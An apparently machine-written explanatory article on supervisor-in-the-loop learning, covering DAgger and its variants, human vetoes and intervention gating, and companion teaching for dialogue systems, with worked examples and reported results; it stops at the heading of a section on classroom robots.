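# Supervisor-in-the-loop learning: how an expert guides an autonomous system through its early interactions

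## Who the supervisor is and how an agent can learn from one

In supervisor-in-the-loop learning, an expert watches an autonomous system as it enters service, corrects it when it goes wrong and steps back as it improves. Researchers have tried this with robots, cars, dialogue systems and software agents. The details vary widely, but the expert and the system have nearly the same roles in each case.

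Supervisor-in-the-loop learning resembles training in a call centre. A trainee takes a call from a customer who wants to move a delivery, and an experienced colleague listens in. The colleague can whisper an answer before the trainee speaks, take over the call, or go through the mistakes after the customer hangs up. The trainee corresponds to the *agent*, the autonomous system; the customer to the *user*, the person the agent serves; and the colleague to the *supervisor*, the expert who watches and can steer. The user and supervisor are usually different people who know different things. The customer knows which day suits, while the colleague knows the company's rules and can hear that the trainee is about to break one. Some set-ups have no user, as when a robot arm learns to push blocks apart on a bench.

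### Policy, reward and Q-value

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Its *reward* is a number it receives after an action that measures how well it did. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual notation, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. The example below leaves the discount out.

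Suppose a telephone agent loses 1 point for every turn of the conversation and gains 20 if it makes the right booking. The caller has mumbled a date. If the agent books at once, it gets the date right 60% of the time, so the Q-value of booking is 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11. If it reads the date back first, it takes a second turn but gets the date right 90% of the time, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, and a policy that chooses the action with the higher Q-value reads the date back.

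If the penalty for each turn rises from 1 point to 8, booking at once is worth 12 − 8 = 4 points and reading the date back is worth 18 − 16 = 2, so the same agent stops checking. It hears dates as well as before, but its aim has changed. *Goal refinement* is any guidance that changes an agent's aim in this way, as opposed to guidance that helps the agent reach the aim it already has.

In *reinforcement learning* the agent learns its Q-values, or its policy directly, by trying actions and adjusting to the reward it receives. Learning one video game this way can take millions of samples, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, and many of those samples will be mistakes. In *imitation learning* the agent needs no reward. It learns from recordings of an expert doing the task, which pair each situation with the action the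 expert took. In the plain version, called behavioural cloning, the agent learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. A more elaborate version, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the recordings to estimate the reward the expert seems to be pursuing and then trains the agent on that reward.

### Why copying fails, and what DAgger does about it

An agent trained by behavioural cloning learns only from situations the expert visits, so as soon as it makes a small error, it is in a situation it wasn't trained on. Similarly, a trainee who has studied a hundred recordings of an expert's calls has probably never heard the expert recover from giving out the wrong account number, because the expert doesn't make that mistake.

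Suppose the agent errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and the task lasts T steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the agent would make about Tε of them. But one error can lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it may keep erring until the end. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the worst case at T²ε. For a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 expected errors instead of 0.1.

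Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the recordings.
2. The agent runs its own policy, errors included, and the recorder stores every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action he or she would have taken.
4. The agent retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

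After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has a total cost at most uTε above the expert's, plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger helps when an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, because u is then small and the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

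Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. More laps of expert driving did not improve the agent that only copied the expert, because the laps were all much alike. The agent trained with DAgger, at one lap of training per round, no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In a test on Super Mario Bros., the copying agent often got stuck against obstacles. The expert there was a planning program that always jumped from well before an obstacle, so the agent had no example of getting free to learn from.

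### What labelling costs people

A planning program can label situations indefinitely, but people find it hard. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one block clear of its neighbours. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller and then continued in two ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, which was DAgger-style labelling, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts on video at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with the labelling about 40%.

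One cause was inconsistent labeling. When five of the students used the mouse to label runs they had steered themselves, the labels matched their steering poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The robot's mistakes also led it into positions that required complicated recoveries, which were harder to learn. The study had only ten participants and one task, so it is weak evidence against DAgger in general. In the same team's simulations, which used a perfect artificial supervisor, DAgger did better than copying when the agent's model was simple and equally well when the model was flexible.

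*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why people are bad at labelling actions when they don't have full control. A driver steers by feeling the car respond, but a person who labels a recording, or whose steering input never reaches the wheels, feels no response. One version of DAgger makes a weighted random choice at every step between carrying out the expert's action and the agent's, which feels to the expert like a lag in the controls. People often overcorrect to compensate for a lag, and the agent then learns the overcorrection.

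### Four forms of guidance

Labels given after the fact are one of several kinds of guidance. The important difference between these kinds is when the supervisor gives the guidance relative to the agent's action.

| Form | When it acts | What the supervisor supplies | Can it stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Before the agent acts at all | The task itself, done properly | Only indirectly, by giving the agent a safer start |
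| Veto | After the agent proposes an action, before anything happens | A refusal, often with a safe substitute | Yes |
| Intervention | During the run, once trouble shows | Control of the system, and the actions that lead out of trouble | What is still to come, but not what has already happened |
| Critique | After the agent has chosen, usually after the effect | A judgement, good or bad | No; it changes later choices |

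Many systems combine these forms. In companion teaching, for example, a human teacher works alongside a dialogue system, and in SPARC, a teacher trains a classroom robot.

*LazyDAgger* (2021) describes learning from demonstrations as the approach with the smallest burden on the supervisor, who hands over a batch of recordings and has nothing more to do once training begins.

The veto is the strictest form. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a small grid on which an agent looks for a goal worth +1 among lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and still sends it the −200, so the agent learns from the penalty without ever touching the lava.

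*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used three Atari games to test whether an agent's catastrophic actions need to be blocked or whether penalizing them is enough. A person watched the first four and a half hours of play and blocked every action that would have led to a chosen "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A classifier trained on those decisions, the Blocker, then took over. In Pong and Space Invaders the agent caused no catastrophes during training. In Road Runner, where the agent can die in more ways, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 but did not reach zero. Agents that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong this happened because of forgetting. Once the agent avoided the danger zone, it stopped seeing examples of it, its estimate of the danger drifted, and it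 tried the zone again.

These conditions made a veto relatively easy. The researchers slowed the games down for the human overseer and chose only catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could avert. A supervisor who must foresee a disaster hundreds of steps ahead has a much harder job.

Critique can't protect an agent from its mistakes, but it can teach the agent while requiring the supervisor only to judge. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes an agent that was trained only on human approval and disapproval and ended up playing better than its trainers. The difficulty is deciding how the agent should interpret "good" or "bad". One interpretation treats each judgment as a vote on the action. If the trainer is right with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" votes than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is correct is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).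 For a trainer who is right 80% of the time and a lead of two votes, this is about 94%. Another interpretation treats critique as reward, which makes it a form of goal refinement, since the agent now works for the trainer's approval. A third treats it as a comparison with the agent's present standard, so the trainer praises the same action less as the agent improves. If the agent interprets critique differently from how the trainer means it, training can fail to settle on a good policy.

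### Who decides when the supervisor steps in

Intervention needs a rule for when control changes hands, called *gating*. Kelly and colleagues let the human expert decide. The agent drives until the expert judges that the car has entered a dangerous region. The expert then takes over by turning the wheel, keeps sole control until the car is safe again, and presses a button to hand it back. The agent trains only on the expert's actions during the initial demonstrations and these takeovers. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the copying policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that so few test runs prove little, though their method also did better in simulation.

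Human gating depends entirely on the supervisor's attention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) criticizes such systems for generally leaving the operator responsible for monitoring, timing and corrective action. Supervisors also intervene late. According to *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), one robot system discards the data from just before each takeover because the person needed time to react and the robot was already going wrong.

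The alternative is agent gating, in which the agent asks for help. ThriftyDAgger, as summarised in *Physical AI* (2026), does this when the situation is novel, which it detects from disagreement among several copies of the policy, or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The supervisor can look away between requests, but the agent has to recognise when it doesn't know what to do. Saunders and colleagues say that where safety is at stake, any such scheme must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The choice between the two approaches seems to depend on how much harm a missed request could do, which could range from a dropped block to a death caused by a car in the wrong lane.

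### The cold start, and how guidance fades

The *cold start* is the period at the beginning when an untrained agent performs badly and has little data. The agent makes more mistakes during this period, and its data is also less useful. Kelly and colleagues point out that an untrained policy spends its time in situations that no competent driver will ever visit, so labels collected there add little. For that reason, they gave every method in their comparison 10,000 recorded expert actions to start with.

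Early choices can do lasting damage as well. Laskey and colleagues describe a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. A poor first policy takes the mud. The expert marks that one turn as wrong, but every later label shows how best to drive in mud, and the agent agrees with nearly all of them, so it does well by DAgger's measure. Laskey and colleagues proved that in some environments this kind of learner can settle permanently on the wrong road even with unlimited data, whereas learning from demonstrations alone finds the right one. In their construction, the proven lower bound on the probability of this failure shrinks exponentially with the number of initial demonstrations. Timing also matters within a single run, because the earlier a mistake happens, the more of the task it can spoil. Together, these points make a fairly strong case for concentrating the supervisor's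 attention early.

*Fading* is the withdrawal of that attention, and it can follow a timetable. In one version of DAgger, the expert's share of the actions starts at 100% and halves every round. In the Mario experiment, this did slightly better than removing the expert after the first round, and a slower decline of a tenth per round did worse than either within the 20 rounds allowed. Fading can also happen without a timetable. With human gating, the supervisor has fewer reasons to step in as the agent improves, as *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes for a robot that learns first from demonstrations and then from takeovers. Kelly and colleagues' last round of training produced fewer labels than planned because the car had stopped getting into trouble.

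To estimate where a supervisor can safely stop watching, which a drop in takeovers does not show, Kelly and colleagues measured how much several copies of the policy disagreed each time the expert took the wheel. They averaged the last quarter of these measurements to set a threshold. In simulation, an agent that started where disagreement was below the threshold had one-twelfth the collision rate of an agent that started above it.

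Fading matters because watching takes a lot of human time, and it can take more as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time by multiplying the time per judgement, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs for training. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little over four hours. An agent that already avoids catastrophes attempts one only about every 100,000 observations, and the same calculation then gives 110 days.

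### The older engineering account

Engineers had described the supervisor's job long before machines could learn much from one. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, report on a workshop about people who oversee power plants, aircraft and other largely automatic systems. The term *supervisory control* comes from an analogy with managing staff: the supervisor gives general directions, subordinates turn them into detailed actions, and a summary comes back up. The work runs in a cycle of five stages, which Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, give under the names most people now use:

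- **Plan:** decide on goals, limits and strategy.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions for the machine.
- **Monitor:** watch the machine carry them out, with small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** revise the instructions or take direct control.
- **Learn:** draw lessons for the next plan.

The stages form loops that run at different speeds. The supervisor adjusts almost continuously while monitoring, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a while, and lessons reach the plan only over long periods. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published another list, which has six functions and treats diagnosing a problem as a separate step before intervening.

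Sheridan and Hennessy also discuss trust, which the learning literature tends to leave out. How much an operator checks a system depends on how trustworthy it seems. An operator who distrusts a good system spends extra time checking it and may end up doing the task by hand. By this account, a learning agent can improve without saving its supervisor any work if the supervisor can't see the improvement.

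### Guidance that teaches and guidance that is only obeyed

In Sheridan's cycle, the human is the learner. "Teach" means giving the machine instructions, which it carries out. In DAgger, the machine itself changes, because each label alters its *parameters*, the stored numbers that determine its policy. Both count as guidance, and they can look the same while the supervisor is present. The difference shows when the agent faces the same situation again without the supervisor. An agent that only followed instructions will repeat its old mistake, whereas one whose parameters were updated will tend to act differently.

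An agent may learn from a veto or only obey it. In the lava example, the blocked agent also received the −200 penalty, which its learning algorithm used to make the move less likely. Without the penalty, the veto would still keep the agent out of the lava, but the agent could go on proposing the same step forever. Obedience without learning has advantages. An instruction takes effect at once, and the supervisor can withdraw it as easily as give it, whereas a parameter update may fade, as in Pong, or preserve the supervisor's errors. But if the agent doesn't learn from guidance, the supervisor has to repeat it every time.

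A supervisor's guidance can also be kept outside the agent. The Blocker, from Saunders and colleagues, stores a human's vetoes in a separate classifier, and it kept working when they attached it to different Pong agents, including one they had trained to seek out the danger zone. Park and colleagues observed 19 software developers and studied online discussions. They found that people who kept repeating the same guidance to a coding agent saved it as a reusable asset, so it outlasted the session without any change to the agent's parameters.

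## A human teacher beside a dialogue system

A task-oriented dialogue system talks with a caller to get one thing done, such as finding a restaurant. Its central part, the *dialogue manager*, has two components. The *state tracker* keeps a running estimate of what the caller wants, for example that the food is probably Italian and the area is still unknown. The *policy* then picks the next move, such as asking for the area, confirming the food or offering a restaurant. Many commercial systems use hand-written rules as the policy. These give acceptable service from the first day but don't improve with use. A policy that learns by reinforcement can improve, but it handles its first conversations badly, and callers who get bad service stop calling, so the system never collects the data it needs to get better.

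In *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed handling this cold start with a human teacher who sits in on calls while the policy is still learning. They judge a system that learns on real callers by its *safety*, meaning whether the service stays acceptable during learning, and its *efficiency*, meaning how quickly it reaches a satisfactory level. Most earlier work had aimed at efficiency, but Chen and colleagues argue that safety has to come first, because even an efficient system can't learn if no one calls it.

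### What the teacher sees and can do

At each turn the system converts the caller's speech into text, the tracker updates its state, and both the policy and the teacher receive that state. The teacher then decides whether to step in. A teacher who steps in with an answer chooses one of the system's own actions, and the system turns the choice into speech. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to call centres, where staff already consult the system's database results and often pick a reply from a list of suggestions instead of typing one.

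A weakness of sharing the state is that, if the tracker has recorded "Indian" as "Italian", a teacher who reads only the state will make the same mistake as the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) later applied companion teaching to the tracker.

The teacher can guide the policy in three ways:

- **Critic advice.** The teacher gives the agent an extra reward for the turn, positive or negative. The agent learns which moves were good, but the caller has already heard the bad ones.
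- **Example action.** The teacher picks the action, and the system carries it out instead of its own. This is an intervention that lasts one turn. The agent treats the teacher's action as if it had been trying something out itself, and updates its Q-values with whatever reward follows. The caller never hears the bad move, but the teacher has to work out the right one, which takes longer than judging.
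- **Example action with predicted critique.** The teacher supplies actions, and the system uses them to train a model that goes on giving critique when the teacher is away.

### Predicted critique, turn by turn

The third strategy works as follows.

1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. If the teacher is teaching on this turn, the teacher's action replaces the proposal, and the agent gets a bonus δ on top of its ordinary reward. The system stores the state together with the teacher's action.
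3. Once the store is large enough, the system trains a small model on it to predict which action the teacher would take in a given state. It retrains the model at intervals as the store grows.
4. When the teacher is absent, the model names the teacher's most likely action and gives it a probability p. If the agent has chosen the same action, it gets a bonus of δ × p. If it has chosen another, it loses δ × p.
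5. The agent stores the turn with the adjusted reward and updates its policy.

In the experiments, the agent loses 1 point every turn and gains 30 at the end of a successful dialogue, and δ is 1. Suppose the teacher is away and the model predicts "confirm the food" with probability 0.8. If the agent also chooses to confirm the food, its reward for the turn is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. If it offers a restaurant instead, the reward is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. The agent receives this 1.6-point difference immediately, whereas the 30 points for success come only at the end, when it has to work out which of its moves earned them. If the predicted probability is 0.3, the difference shrinks to 0.6, so a less certain prediction has less influence.

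This critique is also a form of goal refinement, because the agent receives it as reward. In a dialogue of 20 turns, the longest allowed, agreement can earn at most 20 points, so success still counts for more. But the bonus also reduces the penalty for long dialogues. An agent that agrees with a model at probability 0.8 loses 0.2 points for an extra turn instead of 1. The published algorithm also never switches off the predicted critique, so if the agent could eventually do better than its teacher, the critique would keep pulling it back towards the teacher's habits.

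### The first simulations

Chen and colleagues tested the strategies on restaurant search, using data from a public competition on state tracking. The system could search by four restaurant features and had 16 possible actions. A program simulated the caller. The "teacher" was a policy the researchers had already trained, which succeeded in 78% of dialogues. It could teach for only 1,500 turns and used them all at the start. In the group's later work, a simple rule-based system averaged between four and five turns per dialogue, so 1,500 turns would cover roughly 300 calls.

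After 500 dialogues, the agent that learned from example actions with predicted critique succeeded in nearly 70% of test dialogues. Chen and colleagues report that this was 22.4% above the agent without a teacher and about 10% above the agent with only example actions. The combined strategy also kept the average success rate above 70% throughout training, and example actions alone did about as well.

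The training curve somewhat overstates the method's performance. Each point averages the previous 1,000 dialogues, and the teacher chose the actions in the first few hundred dialogues of training, so the curve partly measures the teacher's performance. The test result after 500 dialogues is better evidence because the agent was tested without the teacher, but it comes from only three runs.

### When to teach

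Using the whole teaching budget at the start is simple, but it takes up the teacher's time on calls that would have gone well anyway. *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2017), from the same laboratory, compares several rules for deciding when to teach. It rules out schemes in which the teacher picks the moment, because the teacher would then have to follow every call. Instead the agent asks for help, so the method is agent-gated, like several that let one person supervise many robots.

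Two of the rules use the same quantity, the gap between the agent's best and worst options in a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Under the *importance* rule, the agent asks for help when I(s) is above a threshold, on the reasoning that a wrong choice would then lose a lot of points. Under the *uncertainty* rule, it asks when I(s) is below a threshold, on the reasoning that it can't tell its options apart. If the best action is worth 22 points and the worst 4, the gap is 18 and the agent asks under the importance rule. If they are worth 12 and 9, the gap is 3 and it asks under the uncertainty rule. Chang and colleagues set the importance threshold at 5 and the uncertainty threshold at 10, so the agent asks under both rules when the gap is between 5 and 10.

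Neither rule considers whether the call is going well. Chang and colleagues' own rule, *failure prognosis*, does. Their agent estimates two values in place of a single Q-value: the future cost of turns, and the future reward from success. The second of these, T(s), serves as a forecast of how the call will end. The agent asks for help when

T(s) < α × (average of T over the last w turns)

with α = 1.2 and w = 25. They compare T with a recent average instead of a fixed number because the scale of the estimates drifts during training. With these settings the rule is quite generous. If the recent average is 15, the agent asks whenever its forecast is below 18, so it goes without help only when the present call looks at least a fifth better than usual.

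Chang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a call in which a badly trained policy kept asking the caller to repeat things until the caller hung up. The total Q-value was similar on the first two turns, but its two parts showed that on the second turn the agent predicted a shorter call with less chance of success. The rule would have called in the teacher on the third turn.

#### Two measures of how the learning went

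Chang and colleagues also objected to the habit of judging learning curves by eye, and proposed a number for safety and another for efficiency.

The *Risk Index* measures safety. The researchers set a minimum acceptable success rate, here 65%, and add up the shortfall over every dialogue in which the system's success rate is below it. A system that succeeds in 55% of calls for 1,000 calls and then stays above 65% has a Risk Index of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. That is roughly how many more of those calls failed than would have with a system that succeeded exactly 65% of the time.

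The *Hitting Time* measures efficiency as the number of dialogues the agent needs to reach a target success rate τ, here 70%. Test results jump about too much to read this off directly, so Chang and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to them:

f(t) = a − b × e^(−(t/c)²)

Here a is the level at which the agent settles, a − b is the level at which it starts, and c sets how slowly it climbs. Solving f(t) = τ gives

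Hitting Time = c × √ln(b / (a − τ))

An agent that starts at 45%, settles at 75% and has c = 2,500 reaches 70% after about 3,350 dialogues. If it settles at 72% instead, with b and c unchanged, it needs about 4,100. The measure is therefore sensitive to small differences in the final level, and it is undefined if the fitted final level is below 70%.

#### Results

The team tested every combination of the three teaching strategies and six timing rules on simulated callers, with a limit of 1,000 taught turns. They then repeated the tests of the combined strategy with callers who reported only 30% of the time whether the call had succeeded, which is closer to real life. The table gives the results for example action with predicted critique. Lower numbers are better.

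| When the agent gets help | Risk Index | Hitting Time | Risk Index, 30% feedback | Hitting Time, 30% feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 202.9 | 3,204 | 608.2 | Too long to estimate |
| At the start, until the budget runs out | 56.1 | 4,355 | 223.0 | 6,882 |
| At random, on 60% of turns | 65.5 | 2,979 | 226.6 | Too long to estimate |
| Importance | 66.0 | 3,769 | 308.8 | 7,868 |
| Uncertainty | 44.5 | 3,300 | 183.3 | 5,877 |
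| Failure prognosis | 53.6 | 2,798 | 171.5 | 6,753 |
| Uncertainty and failure prognosis together | 54.6 | 2,702 | 155.4 | 8,421 |

Having a teacher mattered much more for safety than the timing of the advice. The worst timing rule in the table cut the Risk Index by two-thirds, and the best cut it by 78%. The form of teaching also mattered. With critic advice alone, the Risk Index ranged from 98.5 to 230.8, and when that advice followed the importance rule, the index was higher than with no teaching.

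The gains in speed were smaller and less consistent. The quickest scheme saved about 500 dialogues out of 3,204, and several schemes were slower than no teaching. Failure prognosis was the only rule that beat no teaching under all three strategies. The figure for early teaching seems to contradict the first study, in which early teaching with predicted critique gave the agent a large lead after 500 dialogues. Both results could be right, because an agent that starts well but then improves slowly towards 70% can reach the target later than one that starts badly and improves steadily.

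The best rule also depends on the callers. When feedback was sparse, combining uncertainty with failure prognosis gave the safest learning but one of the slowest. Neighbouring rows differ little, and each is an average of only eight runs, so the ranking of the better rules is uncertain.

Timing also affected the teacher's workload. Early teaching used up the 1,000-turn budget soonest. When the teacher supplied actions, the rules that included failure prognosis never used the whole budget. Counting turns leaves out some of the work, since a person called in on the third turn would also have to find out what had happened in the first two, and someone would have to be on call.

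### When the teacher can leave

A limit of 1,000 or 1,500 turns ends the teaching whether or not the agent is ready. In a second 2017 paper, *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues used the agent's own certainty to decide when to end the teaching. They modelled this on a new call-centre worker who keeps checking the rule book until confident enough to stop.

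The method uses *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a neural network each time the network runs. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but this system keeps it on during calls. The network evaluates each state 32 times, with a different fifth or so of its units switched off each time. Each run counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value. The agent takes the action with the most votes, and its *certainty* is that action's share of the votes. If 24 runs favor offering a restaurant, 5 asking for the area and 3 confirming the food, the agent offers a restaurant with a certainty of 24/32 = 0.75. If the winning actions in the next two turns receive 28 and 32 votes, the certainties are 0.875 and 1, and the average for the three-turn dialogue is 0.875.

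This average varies a lot from one call to the next, so the system smooths it over a window of recent dialogues. The teaching ends permanently once the smoothed average has stayed above a threshold for a whole window.

Until then, the teacher keeps giving every turn a small bonus or penalty but replaces the agent's action only some of the time, with a probability that falls as certainty nears the threshold. The same probability determines how often the agent trains on the teacher's stored turns rather than its own.

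Chen and colleagues fade the teacher out because an abrupt end causes a drop in performance. Suppose the teacher succeeds in 70% of calls and the agent alone would manage 50%. While the teacher chooses every action, 70% of calls succeed, and the success rate doesn't reflect how weak the agent is. When the teacher leaves, the agent takes over every decision at once, and the rate can fall by 20 percentage points. If the teacher chooses only half the actions, the agent's mistakes begin to show while the teacher can still help, and the agent learns from states that its own choices led to.

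The teacher in these experiments was a set of three rules, applied in order: confirm any detail to which the tracker assigns only a moderate probability, offer a restaurant once at least one preference is clear enough, and otherwise ask for a missing detail. The rules succeeded in 69.5% of simulated calls. The researchers ran 10,000 training dialogues per method and averaged the results over 40 runs. They measured safety much as the Risk Index does, by adding up the shortfall below the rules' success rate.

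| Method | Shortfall | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning network, no teacher | 1,043.3 | 68.4% |
| Voting network, no teacher | 258.0 | 74.9% |
| Teacher chooses the actions for 500 dialogues, then leaves | 48.8 | 75.1% |
| Teacher fades out as certainty rises | 18.6 | 75.1% |

The teacher made the early period much safer, and fading out the teaching was safer than stopping it after 500 dialogues. The teacher did not make the final system better, since the voting network reached almost the same level alone. Much of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the voting.

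The finished agents were better than their rule-based teacher. Chen and colleagues took one agent, which succeeded in 76.7% of calls, and compared its choices with the rules turn by turn. The agent often asked for the area where the rules would already have offered a restaurant. They added a rule to ask for the area in those cases and revised another rule, and the improved rules succeeded in 75.3% of calls.

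This kind of certainty measures how consistent the network's outputs are, and consistent outputs can still be wrong. That seems not to have mattered in these tests, but an agent that settled early on a bad habit would lose its teacher while it still needed one. This teacher could also judge every turn because it was a set of rules and took no one's time. A person doing the same would have to follow every call until the agent was certain.

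### No person taught in these experiments

The main weakness of all three studies is that programs played both the callers and the teachers. The first paper acknowledges that it was evaluated only in simulation and, like Chang and colleagues' paper, proposes trials with real teachers as the next step.

A real teacher could teach better or worse than these stand-ins. A policy with a 78% success rate is a modest expert, and a good call-centre worker might teach much more per turn. But a program answers instantly and always gives the same answer in the same state. A person has to read the state and choose while a caller waits, and will sometimes choose differently in the same state, as Laskey's students did when they labelled robot movements. That inconsistency would also make the teacher's actions harder to predict, and the predicted critique depends on predicting them.

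A later project did use a real second person, though not on the telephone. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent that controls a character in a simulated 3D house. One person, the "setter", gives the agent instructions or asks it questions, such as whether there is a purple rocket in the room. In part of the data collection, a second person, the "co-pilot", watched the agent's view of the house. The co-pilot was told to take over when the agent clearly failed, finish the task and hand control back, which makes this a human-gated intervention. The co-pilot keeps control until the task is finished, whereas the teacher in companion teaching replaces single turns.

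During a takeover, the system blocked the agent's own movements and speech and fed the co-pilot's actions into the agent's memory as though the agent had performed them. Otherwise, the agent would have resumed control with a false record of what had happened. The recordings also marked who was in control at each moment, and the team used these marks to find situations that were hard for the agent and could go into a test set.

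The agent learned after the sessions, from recordings that people had marked. They watched both co-pilot sessions and ordinary ones and marked moments where the character moved closer to its goal or further from it. The team collected about 5.1 million marks and trained a *reward model* on them. The model gives each moment of an episode a score U, and the probability that a person would prefer a later moment (U₂) to an earlier one (U₁) is 1 / (1 + e^−(U₂ − U₁)). This is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if the later one is 2 points higher. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so its training goal comes from what people marked as progress. The reward model's training left out pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them. An average of only 1.2 people marked each episode, so there were few disagreements to resolve.

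The retrained agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which was 93% of the rate for people in the same role and significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation. The study shows that people can watch an agent, step in and hand back control, and that a team can collect large amounts of training data from them. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the co-pilots contributed.

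### Real supervisors between a system and its users

Since 2017, several projects have put people between a dialogue system and its users. *Evorus* (2018) comes closest to the original idea. In this assistant, crowd workers (people recruited online for small tasks) oversee the conversation while automated components gradually take over parts of it. Users get a usable service from the first day, and the system collects training data as they use it. The overseers are a changing crowd rather than one expert, and the designers expected to need them for some time.

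In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018), an expert corrects the agent's record of what the user wants at each turn, and the agent retrains on the corrected dialogues. This is similar to DAgger because the expert corrects the agent in situations that its own policy produced. But the expert is also the user, so there is no separate supervisor overseeing conversations between the system and ordinary callers.

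*A Survey on Dialog Management* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes two designs in which the system decides when to bring in a person. One hands the conversation to customer service staff when a caller's request seems to fall outside its training, and treats their replies as correct. The other asks a person to choose or write the reply when its confidence is low, and adds the answer to its training data. The survey also calls the teacher in the dropout method a human, although the published tests used a set of rules as the teacher.

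In *Goal-Oriented End-to-End Conversational Models with Profile Features in a Real-World Setting* (Lu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), Amazon customer service staff saw four suggested replies at each turn of a live chat with a customer. They could send one, edit it first or write a new reply, so a person checked every reply before it was sent. Across 613 chats about cancelled orders and refunds, staff used one of the four suggestions on 63% to 80% of turns, depending on the model. The models had learned from about 350,000 past chats for each type of problem, but they did not learn from the staff's choices in these experiments.

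Staff rejected suggestions for reasons that would make that training hard. Lu and colleagues examined 200 rejected turns. In 24%, the customer had a kind of problem the models didn't cover, such as one with a gift card rather than a physical order, and a learning agent should take note of these rejections. But in 16%, the staff member had only reworded the suggestion in another style. Another 34% might have been avoided if staff had been willing to send a short filler message and wait for the next suggestion. A system that treated every rejection as critique would have learned to avoid many good replies.

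*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools, where a language model drafted messages for online maths tutoring of pupils aged 13 to 15. Seventeen experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it. They sent 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

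Most of the edits concerned pacing (44.3%) or tone (19.5%) rather than mathematics. Tutors often changed the pacing because the model kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. In the terms of companion teaching, the tutors corrected the choice of action more often than its content. They were responding to the pupil's patience, which a record of the pupil's answers may not show.

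Pupils whose tutors supervised the model did at least as well as those whose tutors worked without it. They got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7%, though the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. A qualified tutor checked or wrote the messages for every pupil, so the trial doesn't show how the model would do alone.

Tutors reviewed every message until the end of the trial, and the team used their edits to audit the model rather than to train it. An edit could affect later drafts only through the conversation history in the model's prompt. The team later estimated the tutors' workload in a small simulation in which some tutors played pupils. A tutor supervising the model could handle 3.5 conversations at once, against 2.3 without it, but each conversation took longer, 5.1 minutes against 3.9. The net gain was about 16% more sessions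 per hour. This is modest given that three out of four drafts needed little or no change, but tutors still had to read every draft.

Real supervisors can therefore work between a dialogue system and its users while the users are still served well. The claim that a limited amount of companion teaching can carry an untrained policy through its first weeks with real callers still seems to rest on simulation. In the school trial, it was the tutors who learned during the conversations. Three of the five interviewed said they had picked up new ways of questioning pupils from the drafts they were checking.

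## A teacher training a classroom robot

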